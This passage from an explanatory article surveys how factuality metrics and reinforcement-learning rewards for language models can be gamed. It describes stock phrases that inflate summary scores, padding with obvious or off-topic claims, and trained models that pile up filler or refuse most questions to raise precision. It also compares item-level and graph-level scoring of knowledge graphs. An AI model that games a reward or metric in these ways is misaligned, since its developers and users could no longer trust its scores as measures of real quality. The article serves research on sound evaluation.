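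A better reason to use Core on ordinary text is that splitters create obvious claims from sentences that are not obvious. Mistral wrote a normal description of North Sentinel Island, which is in the Bay of Bengal and home to an isolated people. The splitter's 80 claims included "North Sentinel Island is a location", "The Sentinelese are a people" (twice) and the fragment "Despite the risks". Core changed this text's score by more than 80%.

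The fine-tuned models learned to exploit plain factual precision, not Core. A model trained to raise its score with Core might well learn to use the school-and-parents loophole, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core cannot guard against every kind of manipulation.

### A neutral phrase that raises summary scores

Padding can also raise a score because the judge makes mistakes. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied six metrics that rate whether a summary agrees with its source document. To find wording that might mislead the metrics, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries under each metric. The pairs included "the document" and "document discusses".

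They then tested the phrase "the document discusses", which is not a complete sentence, both as an entire summary and as an addition to existing summaries. They did the same with a statement that the summary agrees with the document.

The phrases inflated scores on four of the six metrics: SummaC-Conv, which uses an entailment model, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which use models trained for evaluation. On all four, the phrases alone scored on average more than 0.2 points higher than the actual summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15. Scores from ChatGPT-DA, which asks GPT-4o-mini for a rating, barely changed. Ramprasad and Wallace did not class QuestEval, which generates questions and compares answers, as open to this manipulation either, but its scores did not respond when people corrected real errors.

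Individual cases can be much more extreme, but Ramprasad and Wallace picked these examples for effect, so they don't show what is typical.

| Metric | Added text | Summary alone | Added text alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | Assertion of agreement | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Assertion of agreement | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | Assertion of agreement | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
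| MiniCheck | "The document discusses" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Adding stock phrases raised scores, on average, by about as much as correcting factual errors by hand. The gains often exceeded the gap between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and summaries by much smaller ones, so a developer could gain more on a leaderboard by adding a stock phrase than by building a better summarizer. People use these metrics on arbitrary summaries, so Ramprasad and Wallace argue that it is unclear which inputs would count as unfair, even if nobody designed the metrics for sentence fragments.

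Replacing the four weak metrics with GPT-4o-mini would largely solve the problem of neutral phrases such as "The document discusses", because they convey no fact and a better judge would reject them. It would do nothing about obvious claims such as "Collins is a human", because they are true and a judge is right to accept them.

In a further test, Ramprasad and Wallace had a language model add an irrelevant sentence from the source document to summaries that contained errors. Scores rose on most of the metrics, often by as much as they did when an error was actually corrected. The added sentence is correct filler, so any score that averages over sentences will reward it, even if the judge makes no mistakes. ChatGPT-DA, which rates the summary as a whole, was again largely unaffected.

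GPT-4o-mini has a different weakness as a judge. It sometimes relies on facts from its training instead of the source. When the source was accurate, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the source contradicted well-known facts and the unsupported summary repeated those facts, it did so in 3.1% of cases.

### Later tests

No independent team appears to have repeated the padding experiments, though later studies examine related weaknesses. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrites summaries without changing their meaning and finds that the scores from all six metrics tested change to some extent. AlignScore did particularly poorly on legal texts, where its scores dropped sharply after paraphrasing. This supports the finding that wording affects scores, but rewording a summary is different from adding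 obvious claims to it.

Researchers more often test metrics by planting errors and checking that the score falls. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes one such test, GO FIGURE, which covered ten metrics. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which count the words a summary shares with a reference text, sometimes gave the more corrupted summary the higher score. A metric can pass such a test and still reward padding. FActScore fell from 54.0% to 47.7% when Jiang and colleagues planted errors in the biographies, so this test alone would not have revealed a problem with it.

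## What models learn when a factuality score is the reward

In the padding experiments, researchers gave models obvious text to imitate. Training with a factuality score as the reward can also push a model toward such text without examples. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without producing what the designers wanted.

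According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common kind of reward hacking exploits writing style, especially length, because reward models trained on human preferences tend to rate long answers highly. Factuality rewards can make answers either longer or shorter, depending on seemingly minor details of the formula.

### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to reason before answering factual questions. The study first appeared in 2025. VeriScore counts the claims in each answer. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *F* of them, the reward is:

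*F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Otherwise, the reward has three terms. The first is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second rewards detail on a logarithmic scale, so each further correct claim adds less than the one before. For the third, the untrained model writes its own answer and judges whether that answer or the trained model's is better. It is told that it need not consider factual accuracy and should ignore length.

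An early experiment shows why the third term is there. The team asked, "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

For a model with little information about Wildes, a list of correct facts about immigration law is the best available answer under the first two terms. A reply of "I don't know" contains no claims, so it scores 0. An invented biography would contain many errors and score poorly. Thirty correct facts about immigration law score 30/31, or 0.97, on the first term alone. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could output the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and score very well on precision and detail.

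### What each part of the reward did

The team trained versions of the model using different parts of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | *λ* | *μ* | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
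| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the model made more correct claims and fewer unsupported ones, but GPT-4o rated the untrained model's answers better more than half the time. Adding the detail term raised precision further, although a trade-off between detail and accuracy would predict the opposite. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Such safe statements raise both precision and detail.

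Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. Increasing the weight on detail to 0.1 produced the most correct claims of any version, but the win rate fell below 50% again. Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model, so its 23% gain in correct claims over the untrained model came without any explicit reward for detail.

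The win rate is only indirect evidence of irrelevant claims, since GPT-4o may rate an answer lower for other reasons. The study also has no human evaluation. Still, the win rate fell each time the team gave detail more weight and rose when they added the relevance term. Irrelevant padding explains both changes well.

### Why the precision reward made answers longer

Chen and colleagues warn that training for precision alone tends to shorten answers, as many earlier studies found. Yet their own precision-only model made more correct claims than the untrained one, partly because their formula adds 1 to the denominator. One correct claim out of one therefore scores 1/2, while fifty out of fifty scores 50/51, or about 0.98. Ordinary precision would give both a score of 1.

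Adding a claim that has probability *p* of being true changes the expected value of the first term from *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) to (*F* + *p*) ÷ (*T* + 2), which is an increase if *p* is greater than the term's current value. An answer with one correct claim therefore gains from any second claim that is more likely true than false. For an answer with 35 correct claims out of 50, the threshold is 68.6%, close to the 70% under ordinary precision. The added 1 discourages one-line answers, but at ordinary lengths the model still gains most from claims that are more likely to be true than its average claim.

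The detail term lowers the threshold a little. For an answer with 30 correct claims out of 40, the threshold is 73.2% without the term, 72.2% when *λ* is 0.01 and 64.6% when *λ* is 0.1, using natural logarithms. The smaller weight changes the threshold so little that the rise from 30.0 to 38.3 correct claims is surprising, and some of it may be chance variation between training runs.

Before reinforcement learning, the team scored answers by precision without the added 1. They had the untrained model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the answer to each question with the highest precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

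The team also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They paired answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths, so that the model would not learn to be brief. This prevented short answers but did not keep the answers useful. The model had a precision of 67.8% and made 25.7 correct claims per answer, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

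Two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show what the main model gained and lost through training. The untrained model invented many details, including that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left out doubtful names and numbers and added the hospital's address. It also wrote that Bellevue "is equipped to handle emergency situations", which is true of most hospitals.

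### Rewards that require an error-free answer

Another approach gives no partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which an answer receives a reward of 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an answer earns the reward only if none of its claims are wrong, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right. An answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of earning the reward, and one with twenty has a 36% chance. Adding obvious claims cannot improve those odds, so this reward removes the incentive to pad. But it strengthens the incentive to be brief, because each uncertain claim puts the whole reward at risk, while a refusal earns it in full.

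Even so, Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the share of incorrect claims from the model Qwen3-8B by 39.3% while keeping nearly the same number of correct ones. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on a continuous VeriScore reward. The reward itself does not protect detail, so other parts of the training probably explain these results. The team penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behavior and stopped training if its score on any general test dropped by more than 10%.

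*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward without the drift penalty. An answer scored 1 only if the evidence supported all its claims, and it lost up to 0.2 for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for thin content. The last column of the table multiplies the number of claims by their accuracy. In the FACTS Grounding test, the model answers from a document it is given.

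| Model and test | Claims per answer | Accuracy of claims | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
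| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but the number of correct claims fell in all of them except Qwen3-4B on biographies, where the untrained model had been wrong about most things. The drop was largest on FACTS Grounding, where the models could have looked up what they left out.

The team tried two remedies. The first gave a reward of 1 if a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's answer, regardless of accuracy. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate ones anyway. The relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used did not add detail either. Answers had 29.0 correct claims with it and 30.0 without it. Using a judge to compare whole answers seems to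 keep them on topic without making them more detailed.

The second remedy rewarded the ratio of claims in the model's answer to claims in the original model's answer, capped at 1. Answers became longer late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests. The ratio counts wrong claims as well as right ones, which probably explains some of the low accuracy.

### Rewards for covering a checklist

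A count of claims does not reflect which facts an answer contains. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model for covering a list of facts prepared for each question. To build each list, they had the original model answer the question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts. The lists for a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 11 items.

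One part of the reward is the share of listed facts that the answer states correctly. Another is the share it gets right among only the listed facts it addresses. A third, the truth reward, averages a small model's estimates of how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. The next table shows results on three question sets, LongWiki, LongFact and Factory, as the team changed the weights of the reward's parts. Recall here is the number of correct claims, whether or not they are on the list, divided by 32 and capped at 1.

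| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truth, equal weight | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truth only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

The truth-only model had the highest FActScore in the table, but the judge rated its answers lowest. Giving the checklist half the weight preserved recall and most of the gain in FActScore.

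In another comparison, a simple count of claims came fairly close to the checklist. Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model and trained one version on FActScore plus the number of claims, and another on their full method, which includes the checklist. The claim-count version had win rates of 70.3% on LongFact and 61.5% on Factory, compared with 79.3% and 66.5% for the full method. The checklist's advantage is modest, and the lists take work to prepare. They also contain only facts that the original model could already state, so the trained model gets no reward for adding an important fact that the original never mentioned.

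In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write the lists. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a good answer to a question must or might include, and a third model merged the lists. The team then compared rewards on two small models. In the table, "error-free" is the share of answers without an unsupported sentence, and "coverage" is how well the answer covers the list, scored from 0 to 1.

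| Reward | Qwen3-4B, error-free | Qwen3-4B, coverage | DeepSeek 8B, error-free | DeepSeek 8B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 20.6% | 0.364 |
| Error-free only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 51.2% | 0.163 |
| Error-free, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 49.6% | 0.223 |
| Error-free, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 38.2% | 0.461 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 14.9% | 0.528 |

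The third row adapts the three-part reward described above but replaces precision with the all-or-nothing test, so it isn't a direct trial of the original. Coverage fell below the untrained model's in both cases, and the checklist reversed the fall. Some of that improvement is expected, because the team built the training and test lists the same way. The differences were smaller on CL-bench, a separate checklist test. The untrained Qwen3-4B solved 12.6% of the tasks, the version trained only to avoid errors solved 9.0%, and the version trained on error-free answers, checklist and relevance solved 13.6%.

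*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each term added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. Researchers have tried other terms to stop models from padding their outputs. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, and *Thomson* (2026) describes one that scores the relevance of each claim separately.

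Neither would reliably remove an obvious claim about the right subject. "Michael Collins was a person" is relevant to a biography of Collins, and it is so likely to be true that its expected credit would exceed a modest penalty. A checklist handles this case better because an obvious claim adds no coverage unless someone has put it on the list.

### A reproduction of five methods

The studies above tested their own methods, with different models, data and scores. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, independently rebuilt five methods and compared them:

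- FLAME ranks a model's answers by factual precision and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.
- FactAlign labels answers as desirable or undesirable by their F1@100, and also labels individual sentences.
- KnowRL, designed for short questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal, along with smaller rewards for format and factual reasoning.
- FactGRPO is the reproduction's name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.
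- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, puts that estimate in the prompt, and rewards the model according to both.

The team first rebuilt each of the five methods in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce the published results for any of them. For example, they reproduced FLAME's gain in factuality, but not the finding that it caused no loss of helpfulness. Its win rate against a standard training method was 37.7%, compared with a published 51.2%.

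The team then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table covers 490 biographies. In its last two columns, claims earn credit only if a language model judged them relevant to the request.

| Model | Correct claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
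| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. Only two gains were statistically significant. FactGRPO raised F1@20 by 0.017, and FAITH raised precision on relevant claims, but FAITH's gain is an artifact of very short answers. Results were no better on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests, or on two sets of short questions. On one of these two sets, TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped by about 18 points with FactGRPO and 25 with FAITH.

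These results don't refute the published ones, because Amatya and colleagues trained with much smaller budgets. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. They had predicted a much smaller gain than the published one, and regard the result as a test of a tenth of the budget, not of the method. They also trained each method only once, and had to use substitutes for data or components that the original researchers had not released.

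### High scores from one-word answers and refusals

FAITH had the highest precision on biographies but averaged 0.4 correct claims per answer. Its supervised stage trains the model on short reference answers, such as a name or a date. After that stage, the average biography fell from 274 words to three, and reinforcement learning did not lengthen it.

The score of a model that often gives empty answers depends heavily on how those answers are counted. Amatya and colleagues gave answers without claims a precision of zero, so FAITH scored 10.1% on Alpaca-Fact. Leaving those answers out, as FActScore does with refusals, would have raised its score to 78.1%, well above the untrained model's 61.8%.

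KnowRL's published model shows the same effect on short questions. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its accuracy on the questions it didn't refuse rose from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the original model refused 10.2% of the questions and got nine right, while the trained model refused 93.0% and got two right. The reward for correctness is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so an attempt with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of 3*p* − 1. Refusing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below two in three.

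F1@K penalizes very short answers, but the score depends on how researchers choose *K*. They often use the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding a few terse models lowers *K* and raises every model's score. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.442 with *K* = 5 and 0.331 with *K* = 29. The models' ranking changed little, but FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared when *K* rose from 20 to 23.

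The choice of evidence affected precision far more than any method did in the models that wrote full-length answers. When the team checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia page instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision dropped from 35.1% to 14.0%.

### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues define a filler claim as a correct claim that does not address the question. Their FactGRPO model produced answers much like the one about Leon Wildes. For a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it generated a statement that it had no information, followed by the claim that garden designers consider climate and soil. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. For a humorist called Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple in China, and the answer scored 0.84. For Rangi Te Kanawa, it mostly described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa, and the answer scored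 0.67.

These examples come from a first run in which the team left out the relevance term. Because *μ* was 0.1, the term could have changed each reward by at most 0.1. The team repeated the training with the full reward and found that answers with more filler claims still tended to receive higher rewards. The relevance term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

Less evidence shows that the reward caused the model to write more filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one filler claim, which is at the low end of the range for models that wrote full-length answers. Counting only relevant claims reduced its precision on biographies by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO's precision fell more than the untrained model's, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The reward clearly favors filler, but 400 steps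 may have been too few for the model to learn to exploit it.

Across all the models that wrote full-length answers, counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. These drops are upper bounds because the language model that judged relevance was too strict. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" verdicts but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. If 55% of all the removed claims were in fact irrelevant, the drops would shrink to roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on Alpaca-Fact. These estimates are rough because the team chose equal numbers of claims with each combination of verdicts.

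The same audit found that VeriScore is also too strict. The two researchers agreed with 97% of its decisions to accept a claim as supported but only 65% of its rejections, so true precision is probably somewhat higher than reported.

The relevance filter catches claims about the wrong subject but lets through obvious or repeated claims about the right one. Under the audit's rules, any fact about a person's life or work is relevant to a biography. VeriScore credited one biography twice for saying that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader and once more for saying that she was an activist.

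## Knowledge graphs: when scores for single facts and for the whole graph disagree

A relevance filter needs a question to compare each claim with. A knowledge graph has to work for questions nobody has asked yet, so its developers usually check only whether each triple is true and well formed. This is item-level evaluation, in which a judge grades each triple by itself. In graph-level evaluation, developers grade the whole collection, usually by how well software can answer questions with it.

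The two kinds of score can disagree because a triple's usefulness depends on the rest of the graph. A judge that scores triples one at a time and accepts (diabetes, is_a, disease) will also accept a copy with a slightly different spelling, although the copy adds nothing. Its scores also will not show that the graph lacks any triple about treating diabetes.

The medical triples in the opening section came from GraphMERT, whose developers compared four versions of the system. The version with the highest validity score also produced the most triples, but its graph was slightly worse for answering questions.

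### How GraphMERT extracts triples

Developers often have a large language model read text and write triples directly. Belova and colleagues instead trained a model with 80 million parameters, one four-hundredth the size of Qwen3-32B, the main model they compared it with. The small model learned by filling in blanks in sentences and in triples attached to those sentences. It was trained on about 350,000 abstracts of diabetes research and 28,533 example triples from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies.

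Extraction has four steps:

1. Qwen3-32B, acting as a helper, picks medical terms from a passage to serve as heads. It chooses suitable relations for each head from a list of 28.
2. GraphMERT predicts the 20 likeliest tokens (words or pieces of words) for the missing tail.
3. The helper joins some of these tokens into a medical term. A program discards any tail that contains other tokens.
4. Another program measures how close each triple is in meaning to its passage and discards those below a threshold.

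The threshold removed 91% of the candidates and left 138,201 triples, or 109,293 without repeats. Belova and colleagues warn that too low a threshold floods the graph with triples that merely restate general truths.

Some uninformative triples pass anyway. The system extracted (naringenin, plays_role, therapeutic role) from a passage that describes naringenin, a citrus compound, as anti-inflammatory and antioxidant. The same role would be true of almost any treatment. The training examples may encourage such triples, because about half of them use is_a or its inverse, and these often repeat the head in other words, as in (fibrosing interstitial lung diseases, is_a, fibrosis of lung).

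### Two prompts for grading triples

Belova and colleagues used two item-level scores. For FActScore*, their variant of FActScore, an LLM judge sees a triple and its source passage. Under the prompt, the head, relation and tail must fit together, the passage must support the triple, and "the triple must add new, medically meaningful information to the graph". The team ran the test in two versions, one of which also accepts general truths that the passage does not state.

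For ValidityScore, the team gives the judge a list of triples without any passages and asks it to say whether they are valid and give a very short reason. The prompt does not require new or meaningful information.

The FActScore* prompt calls for new information, but the judge's input doesn't include the rest of the graph. The judge can reject a triple for being obvious, but it can't detect whether the graph already contains the same fact.

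A small check with the validity prompt shows how easily obvious triples pass. GPT-5 graded all 28 of GraphMERT's triples about the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that responds to the hormone cortisol, and accepted 15. One of these was (glucocorticoid receptor, plays_role, glucocorticoid receptor signaling), which GPT-5 labeled "tautologically true". It marked three others as correct duplicates and another as "broad but true". GPT-5's comments identified these triples as uninformative, but it still answered "yes", as the prompt required.

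GPT-5 accepted only 4 of the 24 triples (17%) about the same receptor in the graph that Qwen3-32B wrote directly. All four were specific. One was that too little of the receptor causes high blood pressure, and another was that variants of its gene are associated with type 2 diabetes. The other 20 included serious mistakes, such as listing COVID-19 as a component of the receptor, so Qwen3-32B's graph was not better overall. But the gap between 54% and 17% overstates how much more a reader would learn from GraphMERT's triples on this subject.

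### Testing a graph by answering questions from it

For the graph-level test, the team used GraphRAG (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), a Microsoft method that gives a language model information from a knowledge graph before it answers a question. GraphRAG finds the 30 entities in the graph that are closest in meaning to the question, then up to ten relations for each. It ranks these and puts as many as fit into the prompt of Qwen3-14B, which writes the answer.

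The questions came from the endocrinology part of ICD-Bench, a medical test. The team kept the 69 that matched the subject of the training abstracts. Accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 59.4% with GraphMERT's graph, 53.1% with the UMLS example triples and 50.2% with Qwen3-32B's graph.

This test can register several things that the item-level scores miss:

- If the graph lacks a fact that a question requires, the answer may be wrong.
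- If a question requires two facts, the graph helps most when both triples use the same name for the entity that they share.
- If the graph contains many obvious or repeated triples, these may take some of the ten places for each entity and push out a useful one.

A question-based test checks only the parts of the graph that its questions cover, so 69 questions could miss thousands of errors in a graph with over 100,000 triples. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the graph lacked the fact, the software failed to find it, or the model misread it.

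### The version with more obvious triples

To learn which parts of the design mattered, Belova and colleagues removed them one at a time and rebuilt the graph.

Without *span masking*, the model learns to fill in single tokens instead of whole phrases. Its predicted tokens then fit together less well, so most tails are only one or two tokens long. During training, *dropout* makes the model ignore random parts of what it has learned about each relation, which helps prevent memorization. Without it, the tails are less varied. Without *graph attention*, the model lacks the component that learns what each relation means.

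| Version | Triples judged | FActScore* | Validity score | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GraphMERT | 138,201 | 69.8% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| No span masking | 185,768 | 69.1% | 69.3% | 58.0% |
| No dropout | 138,363 | 69.0% | 66.0% | 52.2% |
| No graph attention | 155,311 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 53.1% |

The version without span masking had the highest validity score, but Belova and colleagues found that its graph tended to fill up with trivially correct triples such as (diabetes, is_a, disease). Short, obvious tails pass a validity check easily. They are also easier to complete, which helps explain why this version produced a third more triples. The team concluded that the graph had lost coverage and fine detail, and that developers should evaluate both individual triples and the whole graph.

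Counting valid triples would not have exposed the problem. Based on the validity judge's verdicts, the version without span masking had about 128,700 valid triples, compared with 95,100 for the full version. (Both figures include triples that the system extracted from more than one passage.) The version without span masking had both a higher share and a larger number of valid triples, but it did no better at answering questions.

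The evidence that the version without span masking did worse is very weak. The difference between 59.4% and 58.0% is one question out of 69 (41 correct answers against 40). The breakdown by difficulty does not clearly fit the explanation either, because a graph without fine detail might be expected to do worse on the harder questions. Averaged over the three runs, the version without span masking correctly answered 2.3 fewer of the 34 questions labeled "easy" or "very easy", but 1.3 more of the 13 labeled "medium" or "very hard".

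The team also gives only one example of the obvious triples and does not report how many there were. The case illustrates well how simpler triples can raise a validity score, but it does not prove that they made the graph less useful.

The version without dropout shows a larger gap. Its FActScore* was only 0.8 points lower than the full version's and its validity score 2.8 points lower, but its question accuracy was 7.2 points lower. A plausible reason is that its tails were less varied, since a judge who sees one triple at a time cannot tell that thousands of others have the same tail.

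The difference here is five questions. Even if only five answers had changed, all from right to wrong, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. If answers had changed in both directions, the evidence would be weaker.

The full version also had an advantage, because the team had used this same test to choose two of its thresholds. They tried various combinations and kept the one with the largest lead over Qwen3-32B's graph, 9.2 points. Another combination had higher accuracy, at 60.4%, but its lead was only 5.3 points because Qwen3-32B's graph did better in that comparison. A graph-level score is also a proxy metric, and choosing settings by it can inflate the result.

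On three other sets of medical questions, GraphMERT's graph beat Qwen3-32B's by 1.7 to 3.7 points. Each set had 61 to 75 questions, so each lead amounts to only about one or two questions. On one set, MedMCQA, the UMLS triples did better than either graph.

### When item-level scores disagree with each other

FActScore* still rewarded generic triples despite the request for new information. When Belova and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-32B, write 100,000 triples, it often produced short tails such as "disease" and "complication". The team thinks the judge accepted these tails because they fit the passage, and largely ignored whether they fit the head and relation.

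| Score | Judge | Qwen3-14B's graph | Qwen3-32B's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore*, passage only | Qwen3-32B | 46.4% | 40.2% |
| FActScore*, general truths allowed | Qwen3-32B | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| FActScore*, passage only | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.4% | 49.1% |
| FActScore*, general truths allowed | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.6% | 44.3% |
| Validity score | Qwen3-32B | 31.8% | 43.0% |
| Validity score | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 66.0% |

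The smaller model scored higher in three of the four FActScore* comparisons but lower in both validity comparisons. According to Belova and colleagues, Qwen3-32B wrote longer, more specific tails, and FActScore* penalized them more harshly. Replacing "Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" with "pilot" likewise gives up detail to reduce the risk of a penalty.

The validity score ranked these two graphs more sensibly, even though informativeness is not a criterion in its prompt. This is probably because the judge checks the relation, and "disease" is a poor tail for most relations. But "disease" is a correct tail after is_a, so the validity score does not filter out trivial triples with that relation. In the comparison without span masking, the validity score rose with the simpler triples while FActScore* fell slightly. Neither score reliably detects triples that contain little information.

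When the team added GraphMERT's own output to the UMLS examples and trained the model again, FActScore* rose from 69.8% to 77.0%, while the validity score fell from 68.7% to 65.1%. They report only item-level scores for the new graph, so it is unclear whether the graph became more useful.

The validity score also ranks some graphs strangely. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the UMLS triples scored 53.4%, well below the 68.7% for the graph that GraphMERT built after learning from them. Belova and colleagues treat UMLS as the gold standard, so it is unlikely that nearly half its triples are faulty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, UMLS scored slightly higher than GraphMERT's graph, 82.5% to 81.3%.

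### When the model already knows the answer

Belova and colleagues acknowledge that GraphRAG combines knowledge from the graph with knowledge from the language model's training, so its accuracy does not isolate the graph's contribution. They also note that the software searches mainly by entity and gives relations a secondary role, so it may miss the most relevant part of the graph.

The effect can be large. In *TRIAGE*, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) propose separate measures for single triples, for the graph's structure and for its use in answering questions. To test the question-answering measures, they wrote 96 answerable questions about how entities in a small graph are related and ran each through five retrieval methods, giving 480 cases. For each case, they recorded how many of the question's entities the method retrieved, whether it retrieved everything in the correct answer,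 and whether the model's reply was correct.

| Entities retrieved | Cases | Complete answer was in the retrieved facts | Model answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 70 | 44.3% | 77.1% |
| Half or more, but not all | 165 | 45.5% | 84.2% |
| All | 245 | 98.4% | 91.4% |

Good retrieval added 54 percentage points to the share of cases where the complete answer was available, but only 14 to the share of correct replies. In the top row, 54 of the 70 replies were correct, although the complete answer was available in only 31 cases. So at least 23 correct replies were given without the complete answer available.

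Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted a reply as correct if it contained one right answer but required the retrieved facts to include every entity in the answer. The 480 cases also come from only 96 questions. Still, a capable model can answer correctly even when the graph is missing facts, so question accuracy alone can make a poor graph look adequate.

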